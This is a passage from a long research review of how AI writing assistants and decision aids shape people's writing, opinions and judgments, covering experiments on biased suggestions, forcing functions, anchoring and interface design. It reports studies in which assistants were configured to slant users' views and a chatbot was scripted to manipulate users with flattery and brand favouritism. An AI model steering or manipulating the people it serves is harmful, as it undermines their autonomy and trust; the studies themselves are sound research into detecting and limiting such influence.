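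To see whether the assistant's ideas appeared in participants' writing, the researchers sorted the writing and the suggestions into 20 topics, such as privacy, loneliness and staying informed. GPT-3.5 proposed topics for a sample of sentences, clustering software grouped them, and two researchers merged and split the groups by hand. GPT-4o then labelled each stretch of text a participant typed between pauses and the suggestions that followed it. The researchers reviewed samples of the labels but give no accuracy figure.

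The more often an assistant suggested a topic, the more people wrote about it. Addiction and distraction, for example, made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text in its users' posts. Across the 20 topics and two assistants, a topic's share of the suggestions accounted for 85% of the variation in its share of the finished text.

Much of that is unsurprising, because the finished text includes the accepted suggestions. Bhat and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on only the words that people had typed themselves:

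| Measure | All text | Self-written text only |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in topic share that suggestions account for | 85% | 51% |
| Extra words on a topic for each suggestion about it | 4.43 | 1.95 |
| Odds of writing about a topic after at least one suggestion on it | 3.97 times as high | 1.65 times as high |

The correlations are weaker but still clear in text people wrote themselves, which fits the interviewees' accounts of expanding on the AI's points or arguing with them. But the researchers describe this part of the study as exploratory, and the correlations could have other causes.

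Influence also runs from the writer to the assistant, since someone who starts a sentence about bullying is likely to get a suggestion about bullying. Both assistants often brought up common topics such as friends and family, which people writing about social media would probably mention anyway. Two extra words per suggestion is also a small number, and some of those words may only be the start of a sentence that the AI finished.

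The comparison between groups is stronger evidence because Jakesch and colleagues assigned the assistants at random. People with the favourable assistant devoted more of their text to global connections than the control group did, and people with the critical one devoted more to addiction, bullying and loneliness. The assistants must have caused this difference, but it was measured in the finished posts, which include the suggested words people accepted. The claim that suggestions change what people write in their own words still rests on the correlations. An experimenter could test it by randomly choosing which topics the assistant raises, regardless of what the writer has typed, and counting only the words people wrote themselves.

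All the logs come from people writing about one topic with GPT-3. Several interviewees found its suggestions generic, which left writers something to add. A current model with access to a writer's old messages might also supply the personal example, leaving the writer less to do in the personalisation step.

### Why writers felt in control

Most interviewees said they had been in control throughout, and they were right in the sense that they could ignore, delete or reword any suggestion. One noticed that they had moved away from their initial neutral position, but was comfortable with this because they could always take the words back. Another said that, because they had rejected some suggestions, they had not been influenced at all.

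A writer who rejects some of an assistant's suggestions is probably paying attention, but the assistant may still have influenced them. Writers choose which suggestions to use, but not which ideas the assistant offers. For example, someone who is shown twenty criticisms of social media and rejects half of them has judged each one, but has still spent the session thinking about criticisms.

Bhat and colleagues compare this to agenda-setting, the theory that news organisations influence what people think about more than what they think. The comparison is helpful, but newspaper readers usually know that an editor chose the stories, whereas inline suggestions appear in the middle of the writer's sentence and, after a little editing, look like the writer's own work.

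The sense of control may even make an assistant more persuasive, because people who feel free to refuse have less reason to be on guard. Bhat and colleagues cite research on self-persuasion which found that people are persuaded more by arguments they develop themselves than by arguments from others, especially when they feel that the choice is theirs. Their own study could not test whether a sense of control makes an assistant more persuasive, because it had no group of writers who felt less in control.

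One interviewee was glad that the assistant brought up misinformation and hate speech, which they would not have thought of otherwise. But the assistant's omissions in this experiment were a problem, because they were systematic and nothing in the text box drew attention to them.

The researchers suggest that designers show inline text only when the writer's direction is already clear, and put suggestions that might change the topic or position in a sidebar. They also suggest offering several alternatives, so that one polished sentence does not look like the obvious way to continue. These proposals follow from their account of reactive writing, but every assisted writer they studied used the same inline interface, so the study did not compare designs.

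### Why opinions might change as well

Reactive writing explains how an assistant's points get into a post, but not why the writer later gives a different answer in a survey, since people can write things without coming to believe them. Sterling Williams-Ceci, who led the 2026 attitude experiments, told Dolan that they were not designed to identify the psychological mechanism. She listed cognitive dissonance, self-perception and biased scanning as candidates. Jakesch and colleagues had also considered new information and a nudge-like effect. The explanations differ most clearly in what they predict about writers who refuse every suggestion.

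| Explanation | Why the opinion would shift | Prediction for someone who accepts nothing |
|---|---|---|
| New information | The suggestions contain arguments the writer had not considered | A shift, if they read the suggestions |
| Cognitive dissonance | The writer has argued for something they do not believe, finds this uncomfortable and changes the belief to match | No shift, unless their own sentences also moved towards the AI's side |
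| Self-perception | The writer has no firm opinion and infers one from what they wrote | No shift, unless their own sentences also moved towards the AI's side |
| Biased scanning | Points on one side come to mind more easily afterwards | A shift, if the suggestions made them think about that side |
| Suggestion as default | The writer keeps the offered sentence because that is the easiest course | No shift, because they kept nothing |

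The 2026 experiments appear to support new information or biased scanning as the explanation. Dolan writes that opinions shifted "even among" the writers in the testing experiment who accepted no words. In the same article, Williams-Ceci says that attitudes shifted "even including" these writers, and Scientific American also describes them as included in the result. "Including" could mean that they shifted as a group, or only that the average shift remains when they are counted. The choice between the explanations in the table depends on which reading is correct.

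Even if people who refused the AI's suggestions clearly shifted their views, dissonance and self-perception could still explain the shift, because these people might have put the AI's points into their own words, as some interviewees did. Jakesch and colleagues found evidence for these behavioural explanations in 2023, when the model strongly influenced people who often accepted its suggestions. But people who already agreed with their assistant also accepted more of its suggestions, so that pattern is hard to interpret.

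New information probably isn't the whole explanation, since a list of the same arguments had a weaker effect than live suggestions. Jakesch and colleagues also note that posts leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, whereas they should have moved there gradually if arguments had persuaded people one by one. This second reason is less convincing, because writers could see a suggestion before they had finished their first sentence, one good argument can be enough, and the posts contained accepted text whether or not the writer had come to believe it.

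Cognitive dissonance has the longest history of experiments, but recent work has cast doubt on its standard test. Researchers ask people to write an essay against their own opinion, and stress to some of them that they are free to decline. The theory predicts that these people will change their minds more, because they can't tell themselves that they had to write it. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran this test in 39 laboratories with 4,898 participants. They modelled it on a 1983 experiment that had ten people in each group.

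People who had written an essay arguing against their own opinion ended up less opposed to the position they had defended than people who had written about something neutral. Whether the researchers had stressed free choice made no significant difference.

Some critics replied that the "low choice" group had still felt moderately free, so both groups may have experienced dissonance. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) accept that this is a reason for caution and that their result does not disprove the theory. They also point to nine earlier studies that reported support for dissonance although the low-choice group had felt even freer.

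For writing assistants, the more useful result is that arguing for a position can shift people's opinions even when the amount of choice they had about doing so seems not to matter. Self-perception does not predict this very well either, since people who are told to write an essay can attribute what they wrote to the instruction and have little reason to infer a belief from it. Biased scanning fits more easily, because anyone who spends ten minutes thinking of arguments for a policy will find those arguments easier to recall, whether or not they chose to do it.

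The interviews also count somewhat against dissonance. Most interviewees kept suggestions that they agreed with or at least did not object to, so they had little inconsistency to resolve. The failed warnings in the 2026 experiments point in the same direction. Telling people after they had written that the assistant was biased gave them an outside explanation for their essay, which ought to have weakened both dissonance and self-perception, but the shift was no smaller. It would not have removed the arguments from memory. (People may also have ignored the message, or changed their minds before it came.)

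Some interviewees treated suggestions as defaults. One called them "more like a default", and another talked of leaving a suggestion in, as though the grey words were already part of the post. This may explain why people kept text they would not have written, but they could keep a sentence without believing it. A default effect could change their survey answers only through one of the other mechanisms.

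Repeating a model's words in their own writing might itself shift people's judgment. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a study of how conversations with language models temporarily shift people's values, treats this repetition as a possible influence separate from reading the model's output. It cites earlier research in which people who had tailored a message to an audience later remembered and judged the message's subject in line with what they had written.

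The writers who argued back could provide a better test than any of these. If new information shifts opinions, they should move towards the AI's side, if only a little, because they read its arguments. If biased scanning or self-perception does, they should move away from it, because they spent their time thinking of objections and writing them down. An average over everyone who accepted no suggestions combines these writers with others who still adopted the AI's points, so it could hide movement in both directions.

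## Decision aids that give the same advice in different ways

No two people in the writing experiments saw quite the same suggestions, and the questions they wrote about had no agreed answer. Tasks with a known right answer avoid both problems. A researcher can prepare the AI's answers in advance, including mistakes, and give every participant the same ones. If one group sees each answer immediately and another has to ask for it, the presentation must have caused any difference in their errors.

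A drawback of these studies is that the tasks are often small and artificial. Participants look for themes in word puzzles or swap ingredients in photographs of meals, and little depends on whether they get it right.

### Errors that an accuracy score hides

Suppose that a university employee checks 200 essays for copied work, and that exactly half of them contain some. The university then buys software that recommends a verdict on each essay. In this invented example, the employee's results change as follows:

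| | Alone | With recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Copied essays caught (hits) | 80 of 100 | 88 of 100 |
| Honest essays accused (false alarms) | 20 of 100 | 31 of 100 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 78.5% |
| Sensitivity, d' | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| Evidence threshold, c | 0 | −0.34 |

Accuracy has hardly moved, but false accusations have risen by half. Signal detection theory explains the change with the two numbers at the bottom of the table. It assumes that essays vary in how much evidence of copying they give the reader, and that this evidence forms one bell curve for honest essays and another for copied ones. The curves overlap because some honest essays look suspicious and some copied ones look innocent. The reader accuses the student whenever the evidence passes a threshold.

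Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, or how well the reader can tell the essays apart. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks. Researchers calculate both from the hit rate, H, and the false alarm rate, F:

d' = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5[Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a proportion into a distance from the centre of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. Z(0.5) is 0, Z(0.8) is 0.84 and Z(0.2) is −0.84. Working alone, the employee has a d' of 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68, and c is 0 because the two values cancel out. With the software, Z(0.88) is 1.17 and Z(0.31) is −0.50, so d' is 1.67 and c is −0.34. A negative c means someone says yes readily. The employee can tell copied essays from honest ones as well as before, but accuses students on less evidence.

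Accuracy stays level here only because half the essays contain copied work. If only 100 of 1,000 essays did, the same shift would raise false accusations from 180 to 279 and cut accuracy from 80% to about 71%. An experiment with equal numbers of cases with and without a problem can therefore miss a drop in accuracy that would appear where problems are rare, as in cancer screening or reviewing commands that an AI agent proposes.

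### Recommendations and the evidence threshold

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used these measures to compare ways of presenting AI help. They gave 290 people in the UK sets of 16 words from a collection of puzzles full of misleading clues, and asked whether a particular theme was present in each set. Participants did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. GPT-4 had produced the AI's output beforehand, and the researchers fixed its accuracy at 70%. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five designs:

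| What participants saw | Change in c compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| No AI | (baseline) |
| A yes-or-no recommendation | −0.19 |
| A recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| A recommendation with a tool for exploring other interpretations | −0.21 |
| Evidence and uncertainty to explore, with no recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or sensitivity, but all three groups that saw a recommendation needed less evidence to say yes than people without AI. In the groups that saw a plain recommendation or one with an explanation, this threshold also fell between the first ten puzzles and the last ten. People took longest with the design without a recommendation, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for the plain recommendation.

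Benk and Miller conclude that people keep a stable threshold if the AI helps them explore the evidence without giving a verdict. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for the effect of recommendations. The estimated shift of −0.09 has a standard error of 0.06, so the true shift could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.21 to +0.03, a range that includes the effect of a plain recommendation.

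The paper compares each design only with the control group, but its published figures allow a rough comparison between designs. If the groups were of similar size, the difference between any two of them also has a standard error of about 0.06. The gap of 0.10 between exploring without a recommendation and a plain recommendation could then be chance, but the gap of 0.25 between exploring without a recommendation and a recommendation with an explanation almost certainly is not.

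"Hidden bias" is also a loaded name for the shift. The model's baseline for the threshold c was 1.16, so people were very reluctant to say yes. Even after the largest drop they were more cautious than neutral, and a lower threshold may have been no worse in this task. The sensitivity result is more worrying. Advice that is right 70% of the time contains information, and someone who combined it well with their own reading of the puzzle should have become better at telling real themes from false ones. Participants with recommendations said yes more easily but did not get measurably better at telling them apart.

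Benk and Miller write in their abstract that experts are just as susceptible as novices, but the participants were lay people, and "expertise" meant how much they knew about the task. Those who knew more were better at spotting themes and had about the same threshold as everyone else. That doesn't establish that a recommendation shifted both groups equally, which would require comparing the size of the shift in each group. Benk and Miller list expert populations as future work.

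An earlier experiment, *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, included professionals and comes closer to giving the same advice in two forms. 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to people in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Their decisions stayed unbiased when the system used a flag to describe the case without recommending an action.

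The system was configured to give slanted advice, and changing the interface kept that slant from affecting participants' decisions. The flags may have worked because they left participants to decide what the description called for. Participants may also have ignored the flags, in which case flags from a good system would not help much either.

### Making people think before they accept

Hospitals used cognitive forcing functions before AI researchers did, in the form of checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" that interrupt a doctor's first impression. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) adapted the idea for AI decision aids. Its 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replaced it with one lower in carbohydrate but similar in flavour.

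A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with figures for the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour. On a quarter of the questions it missed the starchiest item on the plate and suggested replacing something else. Some participants saw the suggestion immediately, in one version with a note of the AI's confidence when that was low. Others met one of three forcing designs:

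- They had to click a button to see the suggestion.
- They gave their own answer, then saw the suggestion and could revise.
- They waited 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.

On questions the AI got wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once picked the right ingredient to remove 8% of the time and followed the AI 64% of the time. With a forcing design, they were right 27% of the time and followed the AI 48% of the time. People who had no AI got 49% of the same questions right, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the AI's mistakes.

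Across all the questions, however, people with forcing designs did about as well as people who saw the suggestion immediately (57% against 56%), and both did better than people without AI (42%). Since forcing helped when the AI was wrong, the similar totals imply that it lowered accuracy by roughly five points when the AI was right. Some of the protection came from people rejecting advice in general. Whether forcing is worthwhile depends on how often the AI errs and how much its errors matter. It would look like a poor choice if the AI failed on only one question in 50.

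The three forcing designs did not differ measurably from one another, so the experiment can't show whether people benefited from committing to an answer or just from having time to look at the photograph. Buçinca and colleagues report that people liked the more effective designs less. The stronger evidence for this is that people who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse on the questions it got wrong. People found the forcing designs more complex, but their average ratings of trust and preference were only slightly lower, by amounts that could be chance.

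Forcing may also be most helpful to people who already enjoy effortful thinking and so need it least. The researchers measured this trait, called need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient removed and the best replacement chosen) from 2% to 11% among people high in the trait. The rise from 3% to 6% among the rest could be due to chance. On the simpler question of which ingredient to remove, both groups improved by about the same amount. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites similar evidence that people high in need for cognition gain more from explanations without recommendations.

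Later tests have had mixed results. Vejandla and colleagues tried three forcing designs with 373 people making decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies. According to *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), none of the three reduced the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced, particularly among participants low in need for cognition. The meal task may have differed because people could look at the photograph again and see the potatoes that the AI missed. Thinking hard about one patient can't reveal that a system overestimates how dangerous certain groups are, because that bias shows only across many cases.

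Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested forcing as a defence against manipulation. Their 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to use dubious tactics, such as flattery and favouring a brand. For some of them, a separate program in the form of an animated dog monitored the conversation and warned them when it detected a tactic. Participants who only got these warnings followed 53.7% of the steered recommendations, compared with 71.7% in the control group. Those who also had to write a response followed 63.0%, which was not clearly different from either figure.

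With 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm from the written response. The chatbot also wrote its messages live, so participants did not all see the same words. But the plain warnings did have an effect, unlike those in the 2026 attitude experiments, perhaps because they appeared at the moment of the manipulation. They seem to have worked without making people more aware of the manipulation, since reported awareness was similar in every group and 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message.

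Forcing can also backfire. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles that language models play in human decisions, cites research in which forcing functions made automation bias worse, and mentions alert fatigue among doctors. Someone who stops to think at a required step on the first case of the day may click through it without thinking by the fiftieth. The experiments described here are too short to detect such a change, with 24 scored questions per person in the meal task and 20 puzzles in Benk and Miller's.

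### Who answers first

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's is meant to prevent anchoring, in which the first answer people see pulls their later judgment towards it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly an AI's estimates pulled the judgments of 28 pathology professionals, most with more than 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, which laboratories need to know before some genetic tests. They judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, judged them again with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half the images in each round had a ten-second time limit.

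The usual measure of such a pull is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 20%, the AI gives 40% and the final estimate is 28%, the AI's advice has a weight of 8/20, or 0.4. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues estimated the weights with a statistical model of all 560 assisted judgments. The AI's figure had a weight of 0.44, and the pathologist's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it.

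With the AI, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But when experts crossed the 25% mark, the minimum that one common test requires, to agree with the AI, they more often moved from the right side to the wrong one. They did so in 38 of 67 cases, about 7% of all assisted judgments, and moved from the wrong side to the right one in the other 29. The 38 errors were split evenly between the two conditions, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. This difference is uncertain because there were only 19 cases in each condition.

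Some of these changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. Experts often disagree about tumour percentages, and the same expert may give a different figure two weeks later, but no group repeated the task without AI to measure this variation. Haste could also distort the weights. If a rushed first estimate is mostly noise, it will predict the final one poorly, and the model will give the AI more weight even if nobody relied on it more. The main limitation is that every expert judged alone first, so the study shows that advice can still move people who have already given an answer, but not whether answering first reduced its influence.

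Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, had 70 US doctors diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4, and varied whether they saw its analysis before or after giving their own. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who gave their own first scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% after. The three-point difference between the two orders was not significant, and the trial was designed to detect a difference of ten points. On final diagnoses and next steps, the decisions that matter most to patients, doctors scored 8.9 points higher when they saw the AI's analysis first.

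The AI's output differed between the two groups, so this result is not good evidence against making people answer first. Doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case, and the AI tended to repeat them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor went first, and in 3% when the AI went first. GPT-4 was instructed to analyse each case independently, but it appears to have anchored on the doctor's answers. A fairer test would hide the doctor's answer from the AI until both had finished. Most chatbot interfaces do not do this, since whatever the user has typed becomes part of the prompt.

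Answering first has a cost even when the AI's advice is independent, because people tend to defend an answer they have given. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets, on subjects including skin cancer, fake videos and hotel reviews. When people disagreed with an AI that was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time. When the AI was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. They were good at resisting bad advice mainly because they resisted most advice. (The paper also reports a c, but there it measures a person's readiness to accept the AI's advice, not how much evidence they need to say yes.)

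In their alternative, a person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the decision stands. Otherwise, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. In a simulation using the existing data, this procedure was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who received AI advice.

Part of that gain comes from extra labour, because the procedure needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. When the AI was wrong, the procedure also did about 12 points worse than advice. People and AI often made the same mistakes, and the second person then sided with the AI more than half the time. The procedure did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

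These results are mixed. An experiment with fixed AI output, random order and professionals doing their normal work would settle the matter, but nobody has run one yet. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record an estimate, their main evidence and their confidence before seeing the AI's answer. It leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance or entrench a wrong first estimate. The answer probably depends on whether the accountant or the AI is more often right. Committing first should protect people with good judgment from bad advice, but it should also make people with poor judgment slower to learn from good advice.

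### When explanations help

Designers often hope that an explanation will let people catch the AI's mistakes without any forcing. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the explanation took less effort than solving the problem.

In the meal experiment, the information shown with the advice did not make mistakes easier to find. The AI's carbohydrate and flavour figures described the replacements it suggested, so they did not help users notice when it had missed the potatoes. The list of recognised ingredients left the potatoes out, but to notice that, users had to search the plate for starchy food, which was the original task.

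*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (De Jong, Paananen and colleagues, 2025) reports better results with problems that people can check. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Every participant saw a suggested solution with no explanation, a full explanation, or a partial one that left some of the work to them. The researchers expected the partial explanation to make people think through the problem. It did reduce overreliance compared with no explanation, but the full explanation, which made the answer easier to check, reduced it more.

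If an explanation is hard to check, people may take its presence alone as a sign that the AI is competent. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that users rarely examine each explanation and instead form a general impression of how good the AI is, and that any explanation improves this impression, whatever it contains. Benk and Miller's results fit this account, because the recommendation with an explanation lowered the threshold more than any other design, even though it included signs of uncertainty. *Who Does What?* cites evidence that explanations lead people to overestimate how accurate a language model's answers are.

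Berger and colleagues examined 16 types of explanation and found no clear overall effect on people's ability to tell good advice from bad, or on their readiness to accept it. For expert dermatologists, advice with an explanation was no better than advice without one. These results make sense if "explanation" covers things that work in opposite ways. If the software shows the university employee a suspicious paragraph next to the web page it came from, the employee can check the match in seconds. If it shows a score for "unusual vocabulary", the employee would have to read the whole essay to judge whether the vocabulary was unusual for that student, and may simply find the accusation more convincing.

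## Tools that put one model behind different interfaces

Researchers can show everyone the same advice when an AI only has to name an ingredient or estimate a percentage. This is harder with the tools people use to write, study or run software, because the model produces new text for each request. Someone with a chat window can ask for a rewritten essay, while a margin comment has room for a sentence or two. Changing the interface therefore tends to change what the model writes, even when the model stays the same.

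### Comments in the margin or a chat window

*AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) compared two interfaces for GPT-4o inside Microsoft Word. In both, a student typed a request, such as finding inconsistent verb tenses. The AI's reply appeared either in a chat panel or as comments, each attached to the words it addressed.

Twenty-two university students used both interfaces, in random order, to revise sample essays from the ACT, a US college admissions test. With each interface they had eight minutes to improve one essay's grammar, word choice and style, and another eight to improve a different essay's structure and argument.

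| Average | Comments | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Words per paste, grammar and style | 35 | 199 |
| Words per paste, structure and argument | 69 | 186 |
| Share of the essay changed, grammar and style | 6.8% | 22.5% |
| Agreement with "I was in control of the revision" | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| Agreement with "I am the main contributor" | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| Mental demand, on a standard workload questionnaire | 80.7 | 51.8 |

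One student pasted in the AI's whole revised essay from the chat, read it and thought it looked good. When students used the chat to fix grammar and style, they often also changed nearby sentences that did not need it.

When students worked on structure and argument, the share of the essay they changed did not differ significantly between the two interfaces. This makes sense, because reorganising an essay means changing a lot of it. But an experiment with 22 people will usually miss a difference smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, so there may still be a modest difference.

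The students pasted less text from the comments partly because the comments were shorter, averaging 29 words compared with 302 for chat replies. The researchers also had to give the model different instructions for the comments, telling it to quote a passage and comment on it. They could test how much the position on the page matters by listing the same short comments in the chat panel, much as some people in the experiment on standardized testing saw the AI's arguments as a list.

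Students felt more in control with the comments, but as with the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed, that does not mean they used better judgment. One student in the AnchoredAI experiment liked having to think, "Do I actually want this change in there?" Reactive writers ask a similar question about each suggestion, but the AI's comments still determine which parts of the text they question. Someone could consider 14 comments one by one, accept them all and never notice a weak argument that the AI had not commented on.

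To measure judgment, Lou and colleagues would have needed to plant bad advice among the comments and count how often students rejected it. The authorship ratings are easier to interpret, because a student who has pasted in 199 AI-written words is right to feel less like the main contributor.

The comments took more mental effort, although students spent about the same time on the task with either interface. Lou and colleagues call this a desirable difficulty, a term from learning research for an obstacle that makes people process material more deeply. To support that, they would need evidence that students learned more or produced better essays. They write in their conclusion that the revisions were comparable in quality, but they report no measure of it.

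### Questions about the AI's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) planted errors in a study of tools that show a plan, a list of the steps the AI proposes to follow, along with the finished draft. A user who reads the plan might notice that the AI has misunderstood the request, but might also approve a sensible-looking plan without thinking about it.

The researchers tested cognitive forcing functions, which had reduced overreliance in some decision tasks, on 214 people recruited through Prolific. Each participant reviewed five plans, each with a draft, for jobs such as analysing product reviews or tidying up council meeting minutes. GPT-4o had written the plans and drafts beforehand, so all participants saw the same text. Three of the plans contained an error that carried through to the draft: a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps.

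Participants rated how ready the AI's work was, completed the step for their group, and then rated it again and wrote feedback. The groups differed only in the middle step:

- The control group (60 people) clicked a button to proceed.
- The assumptions group (45) picked at least one step of the plan and identified what the AI had assumed in choosing it, from a list of options or in their own words.
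- The what-if group (50) picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- The last group (59) answered the assumptions question and then the what-if question.

Ghosh and colleagues counted someone as over-relying if they accepted a draft that contained a planted error. The assumptions group did this least and the what-if group most, and only the difference between these two groups was statistically significant. The assumptions group did not differ significantly from the control group. According to the paper's abstract, the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance", but this result shows only that it did better than the what-if question, which may have made people slightly worse at catching errors.

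The adjusted analysis in the appendix most likely counted wrong answers as right ones. After adjusting for the tasks and for differences between participants, it puts accuracy at 33% for the assumptions group and 52% for the control group, whereas the unadjusted results rank the assumptions group highest. It also reports better performance on the drafts with planted errors, where the unadjusted results show worse performance. Subtracting each accuracy figure from 100% gives 67% for the assumptions group, 58% for the group with both questions, 48% for the control group and 42% for the what-if group, which is the same order as in the unadjusted results.

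Even if that is right, the benefit over the control group remains uncertain, because the difference is clear in one test in the appendix (p = 0.002) but not in another (p = 0.33). Dropout may also have biased the comparison. Ghosh and colleagues assigned people to the four groups in rotation, but the assumptions group ended up a quarter smaller than the control group, and they attribute the differences in size to people dropping out. If the least patient people left when they saw the extra question, those who remained would have been more careful reviewers to begin with.

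The two questions differed in how they were written as well as in the type of thinking they called for. GPT-4o wrote the options for the assumptions question to fit each step of each plan, while the what-if question followed a template. Someone who read that the AI had assumed a particular fact might have noticed that the fact was false, so the assumptions question may have helped as much by giving a hint as by prompting people to think.

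The evidence on trust is indirect. Ghosh and colleagues treated a changed readiness rating as a sign that someone had reconsidered how far to trust the AI. People in the assumptions group changed their ratings more often than those in the control group, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for individual differences. A changed rating can also be less accurate, if someone loses confidence in a good draft.

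Participants were poor judges of which question worked. They rated answering both questions as more helpful than answering either alone, but answering both did not measurably reduce overreliance. A company that chose between these designs by asking users would probably pick the one with both questions.

### Outlines and similarity bars

In the plan experiment, people judged a finished draft. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) explored two other approaches, in which a tool offers only an outline and leaves the drafting to the writer, or shows the writer how much they have borrowed.

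In one study, 47 people read O. Henry's story "After Twenty Years", in which a policeman discovers that the old friend he has come to meet is a wanted man. They then wrote an analysis of the friend's decision to keep the appointment, and retold the ending from the policeman's point of view. Each person had AI help with one of the two tasks, either a complete answer for the analysis or a five-point outline with a suggested focus for the retelling.

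The researchers compared every response with the AI's text for that task, even when the writer had not seen that text. One measure of overlap was the percentage of distinct words across the two texts that appeared in both. Seeing the complete answer raised this overlap from 10.4% to 12.8%. Seeing the outline raised it from 8.2% to 8.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The complete answer always came with the analysis and the outline with the retelling, so either the form of help or the type of writing could explain the difference in word overlap, as Welzel and Vincent acknowledge. The difference therefore doesn't establish that outlines leave writers more independent. Word overlap also misses borrowed ideas, since someone can follow all five points of an outline in their own words and barely change their score. More people reported using the outline (22) than the complete answer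 (15), although similar numbers saw each.

Welzel and Vincent then built an editor with bars that show, as the user types, how closely the draft resembles any AI text they have consulted. Four students tried it while thinking aloud. One saw a bar jump after pasting something in and found that helpful. Another tried to push the bars down, and a third decided that they "could rely more on it". A test with four people and no comparison group can't show whether the bars improved their decisions. Students could also lower the bars by rewording the AI's argument, which would hide its influence without reducing it.

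### Suggestions that wait at the side

Bhat and colleagues recommended that designers put suggestions that might change a writer's topic or position in a sidebar. Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, built an editor that works similarly. Writers set up AI "partners" with roles such as finding evidence or challenging an argument, and choose when each may step in. When one does, a small tag appears beside the text and fades after 15 seconds unless the writer clicks it. Clicking opens a suggestion phrased as a question, which the writer can think about, discuss or ask the AI to carry out.

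Sixteen employees of a large software company used the editor for their own writing for a week. They ignored 58% of the 1,100 tags that appeared, and how they responded depended on what had triggered the tag:

| Trigger | Ignored | Opened only | Had the AI write or edit text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pause in typing | 64% | 23% | 12% |
| The end of a sentence | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| Selecting some text | 35% | 10% | 54% |

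Writers often ignored tags that appeared after pauses, which fits the complaint from Bhat and colleagues' interviewees that inline suggestions appeared while they were thinking. A writer has to read at least some of an inline suggestion to know whether it is useful, but only has to glance at a fading tag. The trigger itself may not explain the rest of the pattern, because someone who selects a passage has probably already decided to change it.

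The AI often wrote or edited text even when its suggestions were phrased as questions. This happened with 53% of the 459 suggestions that participants opened, and they kept 84% of the results. They were more willing to let the AI write when they knew what they wanted to say than when a partner was supposed to make them reconsider. One participant argued against always offering the button that makes the AI write, because people might always click it.

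Participants liked the editor and rated the suggestions' helpfulness at 8.1 out of 10. Some said it had stopped them drifting off the subject or arguing only one side. But the suggestions could become hard to tell apart from a writer's own thoughts. One participant said that a connection the AI had proposed between databases and memory leaks "became like a kind of my idea". Everyone used the same editor, and Zhang and colleagues did not measure opinions or writing quality, so the study can't show whether sidebar questions shift a writer's judgment less than grey text does.

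### Practising with AI, then taking an exam without it

The writing studies all ended while people still had the AI or had just finished using it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) tested what students could do after losing access.

The trial involved nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, they came from about fifty classes in grades nine to eleven and attended four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, students practised problems on material they had already covered, then took an exam without AI. A control group practised with only their notes and textbook. A second group also had GPT Base, a chat program built on GPT-4 that the researchers had simply told to act as a maths tutor. The remaining students had GPT Tutor, which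 used the same model with safeguards meant to protect learning.

| | Practice score, compared with control | Exam score, compared with control |
|---|---|---|
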